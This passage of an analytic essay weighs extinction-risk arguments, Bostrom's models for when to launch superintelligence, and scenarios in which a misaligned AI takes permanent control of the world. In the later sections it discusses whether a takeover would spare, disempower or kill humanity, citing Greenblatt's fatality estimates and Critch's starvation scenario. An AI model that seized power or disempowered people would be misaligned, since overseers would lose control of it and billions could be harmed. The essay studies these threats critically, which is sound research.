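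Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, adds that humanity may face the danger from superintelligence only once. Nuclear weapons threaten us for as long as they exist, so the cumulative chance of disaster grows every year. If the first superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, that danger may be largely over, especially if a benign system gains a permanent advantage over its rivals.

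*High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. That is a large gap when assessing a programme meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard (2023) lists 18 premises that the argument may need. An aligned AI would have to be able to stop engineered pandemics, great-power wars and every danger we have not yet thought of. It would also have to stay aligned through all its successors and never come under the control of anyone who wanted to misuse it. People might refuse to accept the surveillance that all this required.

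If each of the 18 premises independently had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are related. For example, an AI that can prevent wars can probably also stop a rival AI. Several premises are about whether the future would be good or how to value it, so the product is not an estimate of the chance that the danger will end.

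In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen says he thinks the main danger from superintelligence is the power it gives people to easily create dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. If he is right, an AI that faithfully served its users could make later centuries more dangerous. To prevent this, the AI would have to restrain people as well as obey them, and it is unclear who would agree to build such an AI.

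Researchers also disagree about how dangerous AI is now. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows AI systems would take permanent control of humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He is criticizing the usual reasons for expecting a takeover, and leaves open that there may be better ones. If AI risk is low, the programme has less to prevent, however safe later centuries are.

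### Settling space and growing richer

Carl Sagan thought every civilisation that survived would have to spread into space, because a single disaster can destroy a species that lives on one planet. Asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. Thorstad replies that asteroids and volcanoes are a small part of the risk. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars would have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but people won't build many of them for millennia.

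Another commenter thought this underestimated how much even a few nearby colonies would help. People on Mars would live behind airlocks and monitor their air closely, so a disease could not easily spread there unnoticed. If the number of colonies doubled every century, there would be over a million after twenty centuries. Thorstad thought that rate was too fast because the nearest star is more than four light years away. The commenter replied that asteroids and artificial habitats in our solar system would be enough, at least for a while. He also suggested that we face the danger from AI only once, and that colonies would then protect people from much of the remaining risk. This argument is stronger than one based on AI or space settlement alone, but humanity would still have to survive AI first.

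Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that wealth could end the danger. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous as technology advances. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. Each country would also prefer that others pay for safety.

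Only the argument from AI gives reason to expect a large drop in risk within a century or two, the period in which the table shows it is needed. That argument also depends more than the others on technology that nobody has built.

### What uncertainty adds

A director who uses expected value does not need to be sure that the danger will end. Rendall suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the programme gains about 20v. At 5%, it gains about 10v. These gains are much smaller than Bostrom's, but they would still make reducing extinction risk a high priority, though not one that outweighs everything else.

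Several of Thorstad's critics make the related point that using the average risk can understate humanity's chance of long-term survival. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The average is about 10%, which would give humanity about a one in 40,000 chance of surviving a hundred centuries. But the true chance is almost 50%, because humanity would very probably survive if the risk were 0.01%. One commenter compared this to a sports team that is expected to win 30% of its games but wins most of them. The team is probably better than people thought, not just lucky. Similarly, if humanity survives for 80 centuries, people will then have reason to think they live in a fairly safe world.

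This makes a long future much more likely, but it doesn't by itself make the programme more valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1v in the dangerous world. It also gains 0.1v in the safe world, where the future is long but there is hardly any risk to remove, so the average is 0.1v. Someone who multiplied the average risk by the average length of the future would get about 50v, which is five hundred times too much. Another commenter noticed this mistake and described it as borrowing the risk reduction from one set of worlds and the long future from another. The programme is worth a great deal only in a world that is dangerous now and safe later.

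### Later events that cancel the effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how long a difference made today will last. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that there is an intelligent civilisation a thousand years from now, and he counts only the benefits after that date.

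Later events can cancel this effect in either direction. If the research saves humanity and a war destroys it in the year 5000, then from that year on the world is the same as if the research had failed. The effect also ends if humanity dies out but another intelligent species evolves on Earth, or aliens settle here, because then there would have been a civilisation anyway. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "nullifying". If q is the expected number of them per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−qt), and the research is worth

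p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−qt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and V(t) is how much better the world is in year t with a civilisation than without one.

Tarsney chose cautious inputs. He assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14. In one version of the model, people stay on Earth and life goes on much as it does today for up to 500 million years. In the other, they start to settle other stars in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and average 300 million people per star. The table shows the value the research would have as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

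| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 47 million |

If humanity settles the stars, the research is better as long as fewer than about 1.35 nullifying events occur per 10,000 years, a risk of roughly 1.3% per century. If humanity stays on Earth, fewer than about 1.2 can occur per 100 million years. Thorstad's risk of 20% per century is too high for the research to be better in either case.

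This changes if we are more hopeful about the research and suppose that $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and that life on Earth eventually becomes a hundred times as valuable per year as it is now. The research then beats the health programmes even if humanity never leaves the Earth and the danger is as high as 0.6% per year, or about 45% per century. Cheap ways of reducing risk can therefore be good value in a permanently dangerous world, but not so good that nothing else could compete with them.

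Tarsney then allowed for uncertainty. If there is at least a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles the stars, and in that case at least a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events are as rare as once in a million years, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. If there is also a one in a million chance that people will build computers around stars to run vast numbers of happy minds, and a small chance of much faster travel, the research is 160 billion times as valuable. A reviewer of the paper thought the chance of such computers might be as low as 10^−1000, which Tarsney considered overconfident.

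Most of the value may then come from outcomes whose combined probability is 10^−18 or less. Tarsney concludes that the case for the research is robust for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on such tiny chances, but he isn't sure that anyone should rely on them. A director who shares his doubts could still give preventing extinction a high priority because of the more likely outcomes, but she could no longer use the enormous numbers that made it overriding.

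### Extinction lasts, but rescue may not

Extinction is permanent, and preventing it once doesn't prevent it for good. Tarsney's model relies on both facts. In the model, an effort to change the future is valuable if the state it brings about would last and the state it prevents would also have lasted. Extinction would probably last a very long time, because he puts the chance of another civilisation replacing ours at no more than one in a million per year. A new constitution may make a less lasting difference, since a later government might repeal it, or might have adopted it anyway. Tarsney therefore suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions, although Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes ways institutions and values could become locked in.

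The loss from extinction is the future humanity would otherwise have had, so permanence alone does not make that loss enormous. If firefighters save a library and it burns down the next year, they have saved one year of reading, even though the first fire would have destroyed the books for ever. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, the loss from extinction this century would be equivalent to five centuries.

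A defender of the priority can reply that people must survive this century to have a chance of making the world safer. This is true, and it is one of the best reasons to care about surviving a dangerous century. But the value of this chance depends on how likely the survivors are to succeed. If they have a 10% chance, and success brings the risk down to 0.01% after this century, the gain is again about 20v.

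These calculations do less to undermine the case for preventing extinction if one values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does. Expecting humanity to end fairly soon may weaken the reason to save it now, but some reason remains, just as a conservator has good reason to repair a fresco that will crumble in five hundred years.

The absolute rule has a different problem. Extinction can only be postponed, so the rule has to require either delaying it or preventing it within some period.

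Suppose the choice is between cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% and cutting the risk in each of the ten centuries after it from 20% to 15%. A rule that puts surviving this century first favours the first option, but the second would add about ten times as much to the expected length of humanity's future. Someone who cares about human survival should surely prefer the second, but seeing this requires the kind of calculation that an absolute rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

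## Building superintelligence as a risky operation for people alive now

Most of the people counted in the case for preventing extinction do not exist yet. Extinction would also kill everyone alive now, but they would eventually die of old age anyway. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the aim is to give those already alive the longest and best lives.

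Bostrom compares people alive now to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have bypass surgery. The operation might kill her immediately, but without it she will probably die within months. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

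### Why a 97% risk could be worth taking

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that those alive now would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, and that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

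At a risk of exactly 97%, people could expect 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

The 40 years is roughly the difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. Bostrom bases the 1,400 years on healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, of whom 0.05% to 0.08% die each year. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at 0.07% for ever could expect to live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. He said in reply to a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

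The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Economists often discount later benefits, and at 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today. Forty more years of life are then worth about 18 of today's years, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest acceptable risk under Bostrom's formula falls to 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72%.

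### When to operate

A patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. Similarly, safety research could make superintelligence less dangerous, though some people would die during the wait. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

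(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula gives 18.6%, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. One more year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting no longer helps. Waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

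The table shows Bostrom's best delays under different assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except for the first row's lack of discounting.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | Launch now |
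| Later years count less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | Launch now |
| Each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of a very long life. The prospect of a better life after launch strengthens the case for launching soon, but only up to a point. With discounting and 10% yearly progress on safety, people facing a risk above 34% should wait even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

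The best launch date also varies from person to person. In the 50% example without discounting, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that much of what makes extra years unattractive in old age is illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

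His model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. At a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40, about 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Most people's risk of dying is low for decades and then rises steeply. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the best delay in the 50% example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The rate would actually rise as people now alive grew older, so the best delay should be somewhere between 9.4 and 20 years.

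Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the actual system to study, so the best approach may be to build it quickly and then pause before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system is ready, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best plan in this case is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready, which leaves a 20% risk at launch. If people could build the system immediately, they should do so and still pause for 1.3 years, even though the risk at launch would be 26%.

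### Ten months or ten million years

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological development by over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity's future lasted one billion, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1% of it, about as much as a one-point cut in risk would gain.

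On the assumptions of Bostrom's 2026 paper, cutting AI risk from 50% to 49% is worth a delay of about ten months, or about three years using the actual death rate. These figures count only people alive now. Bostrom's other calculation counts everyone who might ever live, so the two could give different answers even if he held the same beliefs about the danger of AI in both.

Suppose people wait a century to launch superintelligence, and the risk falls by a tenth each year, from 50% to about 1 in 75,000. In the 2026 model, 92% of people now alive would die before the launch. Average life expectancy for everyone now alive would be about 150 years, compared with 700 if the launch were today. For someone who also counts future generations, the delay nearly doubles the chance of a billion-year future and shortens that future by one ten-millionth.

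Even someone who counts future generations should not wait forever if other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the risk of the launch and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Suppose other causes carry a 20% risk of extinction per century, which a successful launch would remove. In the 50% example, humanity is then most likely to survive if it waits about 30 years, until the risk from AI is about 2%. That wait is far shorter than 10 million years, but the accepted risk is about a ninth of the 18.6% that is best for people alive now.

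Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, for future work. In a note introducing the forum version, he adds that this work "might never get done". He told one critic that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but said it might be one part of a more plausible view.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. A commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, they could wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch to about 6%.

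### Killing 97% of people for certain

Bostrom notes that his measure of risk could stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. A forum commenter used this to build an uncomfortable case. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. With 8 billion people alive, the 240 million survivors would live a total of 336 billion years, more than the 320 billion that everyone would have lived without the launch. In the launch-or-never model, this outcome is as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years.

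Most people would think it monstrous to kill 7.76 billion people so the rest could live longer. The commenter argued that the gamble is even worse than this killing for anyone who cares slightly about future generations, because the killing would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The commenter answered that the problem also affects the models that let the launch date vary. With a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the best time to launch in these models is when the risk is still 32%.

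The difference between killing and allowing technology to advance is real, but it is only a limited defense for a developer who launches a system knowing that it has a 32% chance of killing everyone. The point about inequality is weaker, because an outcome in which everyone dies is perfectly equal, and that hardly makes it better than one in which some people survive.

### What people want besides long lives

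Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on the forum that existing people want more than healthy years for themselves, because they also want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

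That last reply fails because a living person's wish for humanity to outlive her is one of her own preferences, so a person-affecting view that takes preferences into account has to include it. Bostrom can leave it out only because he measures what is good for people mainly by the length and quality of their lives. The gap between ten months and 10 million years therefore comes from whose interests are counted, but the case for launching early also depends partly on how he measures what is good for them.

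People disagree about how strong this preference is. One commenter imagined telling politicians that everyone would become infertile but live out happy lives, and expected almost all of them to call it a catastrophe. Yet nobody in that case would lose any years of life, which is the measure Bostrom uses. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. Both points can be true, since people may care much more about the present and still be horrified at being the last generation.

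The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a more modest one when challenged. Häggström says Bostrom can encourage people to hurry and then reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

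Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire. But he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, and in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without limiting that claim to people who ignore future generations. Häggström's complaint about the presentation is therefore fair, although it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

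### Living longer without superintelligence

Other commenters complained that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. A patient whose heart disease responds to drugs has less reason to risk surgery. If medicine alone raised people's remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the best delay in the 50% example would rise from 9.4 years to 24, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 4%.

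Bostrom accepts the principle, saying that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He told forum commenters that better longevity medicine, or better methods of freezing people for later revival, would be good ways to justify a longer delay. But he thinks longevity medicine has progressed slowly, and that few people would choose to be frozen even if freezing worked. He also hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which he regards as another reason to pause late instead of early.

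The probability of a breakthrough is therefore a large gap in the paper. That probability matters most to the young, because a 25-year-old can wait several decades for better medicine, while an 85-year-old probably can't.

### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence.

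Bostrom responded to a similar objection from Kulveit. He said that in the surgery case the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the options to help her choose. He thinks one can likewise work out how different choices about AI would affect people without settling who should decide. He added that the process that actually decides will probably not be the most legitimate one.

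This is a good defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. An 85-year-old can refuse heart surgery for herself alone, but a launch date for superintelligence would apply to all eight billion people, who would choose different dates. If she wants to launch in four months and a 25-year-old wants to wait 13 years, one of them has to bear a risk that he or she would refuse. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it would still impose that risk on the minority.

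### Whether extinction should outweigh everything else

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that people should stop treating extinction as almost infinitely important. He says the death of every human would be a devastating tragedy, but he thinks it would not necessarily destroy the value of the whole future, because AI systems might go on to build a valuable civilisation. If extinction did destroy all future value, he says, almost any sacrifice by people alive today could seem justified to make it slightly less likely. He would sometimes prefer to speed up AI to save lives, even if this slightly raised the risk of extinction.

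Some advocates of a pause have told Barnett that it could be worthwhile even if it delayed medical progress and billions of people died prematurely as a result. Barnett also turns a common accusation against these critics, concluding that they care mainly about people who might exist in the far future rather than people alive today.

If superintelligence ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, getting it a year earlier would save roughly 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population. Someone who counts only the living should therefore accept up to about 0.8 percentage points of extra extinction risk for each year gained. If we include Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the same 0.8 points would mean an expected loss of about 80 trillion lives, so Barnett is right that future lives decide the matter on that view. The foundation director who regards extinction as ten times as bad as its death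 toll falls in between, and would accept about 0.08 points per year gained.

Whether an AI civilisation would make up for some of the loss depends on what the AI systems were like, and nobody can assume that a system that had killed everyone would go on to create something valuable. Barnett's argument from concern for people now living doesn't depend on that assumption, but it supports building superintelligence sooner only if the added risk is small. If developers brought superintelligence forward by five years and raised the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, they would save about 310 million lives but cause 800 million deaths in expectation, without counting anyone not yet born.

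## An AI takeover that leaves people alive

Suppose a misaligned AI takes permanent control of the world in 2040 but kills hardly anyone. Eight billion people keep their homes, food and medicine, though they and their descendants can no longer decide anything that matters to the future of civilisation.

If preventing human extinction is all that counts, an AI takeover that leaves people alive is a success. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. One is that the systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, and a takeover that spares everyone seems to fit that description. The absolute rule would even require a government to hand power permanently to an AI that was certain to keep humans alive, if the alternative was to stay in charge and accept a one in a million risk of extinction. Bostrom's maxipok would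 not require this, as long as the takeover counted as an existential catastrophe.

How bad this would be for the survivors depends on what kind of power they lose. Bales describes three forms of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. AI systems might dominate people, controlling what they do without legitimate authority. They might destroy people's ability to build good lives, which he calls incapacitation. Or humanity might lose its influence over how civilisation develops, which he calls disenfranchisement. In the example, people have lost that influence but can still live well.

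### Why a takeover might spare people

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asked why people who care most about the far future had turned towards other dangers, such as extreme concentration of power. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in the comments that AI safety isn't really about extinction, because humanity survives in most cases where AI disempowers it. He puts the chance that humans survive past 2100 in such cases at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more.

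He argues that keeping people alive would take few resources. Sustaining all of present-day civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the resources in the solar system, and keeping the species going would take far less. An AI doesn't need to kill everyone to take power. Some humans would survive if even a few of the AIs in charge cared slightly about keeping them. The AIs might do so out of concern or nostalgia, to keep a promise that had won them human allies, or to run experiments on people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers another possible motive, that AI systems might compete for what humans produce. That motive would weaken as machines became able to do all the work themselves.

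MacAskill also thinks that AI would spread to the stars in practically every case in which it disempowered humanity. If a pandemic killed everyone, he expects that another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. He therefore puts the chance that any event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an event before 2100 will meaningfully change the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation, but a lower chance of such an event with effects people could predict.

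If he is right, Bostrom's enormous numbers are a reason to prevent takeover whether or not people survive it. A few billion humans on one planet would be a tiny part of a civilisation spread across many galaxies, so nearly all of its value would depend on what the AIs did elsewhere.

The 1% figure is easy to misread because AI that spreads to the stars counts as a continuation of Earth-originating life. The figure would be just as low if that AI had killed every human and felt nothing, an outcome that even people who would welcome machine successors might regret. One commenter also asked whether MacAskill had allowed for mirror life. Immune systems might not recognise these organisms, which are built from mirror-image molecules, and they might also kill many of the animals from which another intelligent species could evolve.

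If the takeover came in 2040, surviving to 2100 would also mean surviving for only 60 years. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed constant, an 80% chance of surviving those 60 years would mean a 33% chance of surviving 300 years, and a 50% chance would mean a 3% chance. The risk might fall instead. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs care even minimally about humans and can prevent their own values from drifting, they will protect humans indefinitely.

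But Bales points out that people who care about humanity's survival now make many of the world's decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine how this could end. Robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and people no longer have the money or votes to stop it. Most of them starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

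### Why a takeover might kill everyone

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that an AI able to harvest stars could easily spare the resources to keep people alive. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they reply that it would still need a reason to do so, just as most humans could easily feed the nearest anthill but don't. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to live, and the AI would have to prefer their survival to everything else it could do with that power. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave the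 Earth its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

An AI might develop some concern for people during training, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that most kinds of concern wouldn't help us much. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might grant wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. One that wanted to preserve humans might alter them to suit its other preferences.

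Ryan Greenblatt agrees, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that an all-powerful AI with no reason to spare people would kill them all, probably as a side effect of very rapid industrial growth that might, for example, boil the oceans. But he thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people. Sparing them would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He sees a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, perhaps because rival AIs were racing each other. That leaves about a 70% chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

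The table gives his estimates for a world in which a misaligned AI has already taken over.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% | 4% |
| The struggle for power, if expansion does not cause extinction | Kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

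Overall, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at 25%. He counts people as dead if they are altered against their will into someone extremely different.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader put that chance at 10% to 15% at most. If Greenblatt's calculation used that figure, industrial expansion would kill most people in roughly nine out of ten takeovers.

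On the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily use a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. If sparing the Earth requires giving up one galaxy, an AI that would rather have the galaxy will take it, however many others it already has. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources. He thinks this is quite natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The example shows that minds like this can exist, but it is weak evidence that training would produce one.

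The average may also be an unlikely outcome. A commenter on Hutchinson's post thought that a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

Neither side thinks survival would make a takeover acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that confining humanity to a terrarium would waste the universe. Greenblatt says people should act much the same whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humans lose power in both cases and the future would probably be much worse. This view is reasonable for someone who cares mostly about the far future, but someone who counts only people now alive would see a difference of 7.6 billion deaths between a takeover that kills 5% of them and one that kills everyone.

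### Survival, civilisation and influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, distinguishes these outcomes by whether humans survive, whether they keep or can rebuild enough of civilisation for a viable future, and whether they keep meaningful influence over that future or a realistic way to regain it. In the 2040 takeover example, people keep their lives and their civilisation but lose their influence. If a war permanently destroyed industry, the survivors might still govern themselves. Death tolls can't rank these outcomes, because humanity may recover fully from a disaster that kills billions but may never regain its influence after a takeover that kills nobody.

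Multiplying the chances of avoiding each loss gives the chance of avoiding them all only if the losses are independent, and extinction would presumably end human civilisation and influence too. Suppose that after some AI failure there is a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding permanent collapse and a 60% chance of avoiding permanent loss of influence. If so, the 20% chance of collapse and the 40% chance of lost influence both include the same 10% chance of extinction, and the chance of avoiding all three must be between 50% and 60%. Multiplying gives only 43%, because it counts some of the same disasters more than once.

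MacAskill's figure for survival can't be combined with Greenblatt's figure for extinction either, because they cover different periods: MacAskill's runs to 2100, and Greenblatt's covers the 300 years after a takeover.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that permanent loss can happen without a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide AI disaster and a 30% chance that people never recover from it, which makes a 3% risk of permanent loss through disaster. If there is also a 5% chance that people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back, without any disaster, the total risk is 8%, and someone who studied only disasters would miss most of it.

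### One number for two outcomes

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

People who expect very different futures can give the same answer to this question. Two people who think a takeover is 25% likely would both answer 25%, even if one thinks it would certainly kill everyone and the other, who shares Greenblatt's view of what would follow, puts the risk of extinction at only about 6%.

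Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% and thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, but said this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the future is to go badly. It also comes from people most of whom had already decided that these dangers were worth devoting their careers to.

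News coverage can also blur the difference. In September 2026, the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the researcher Paul Christiano's warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive.

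Surveys that ask only about deaths have the opposite problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a definition that excludes the 2040 takeover. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly.

A broader question can also make people seem to agree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes sceptics and worried experts whose forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI were about 20 percentage points apart. When the question covered extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried experts' was 40%. The longer period may explain some of the narrowing, but people could also give similar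 answers to this question while fearing different outcomes.

### Which work serves which aim

Research that prevents AI takeover prevents both disempowerment and any extinction that would follow. Hutchinson adds that a pause in AI development would give the world time to prepare for many kinds of danger, and that good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies would help people find out about those dangers. Defences against AI-assisted biological weapons mainly reduce the risk of extinction, and would do little to stop an AI that took control without killing anyone. Keeping people able to overrule or replace the AI systems they rely on mainly guards against gradual disempowerment, though in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario it might also have saved people from starving.

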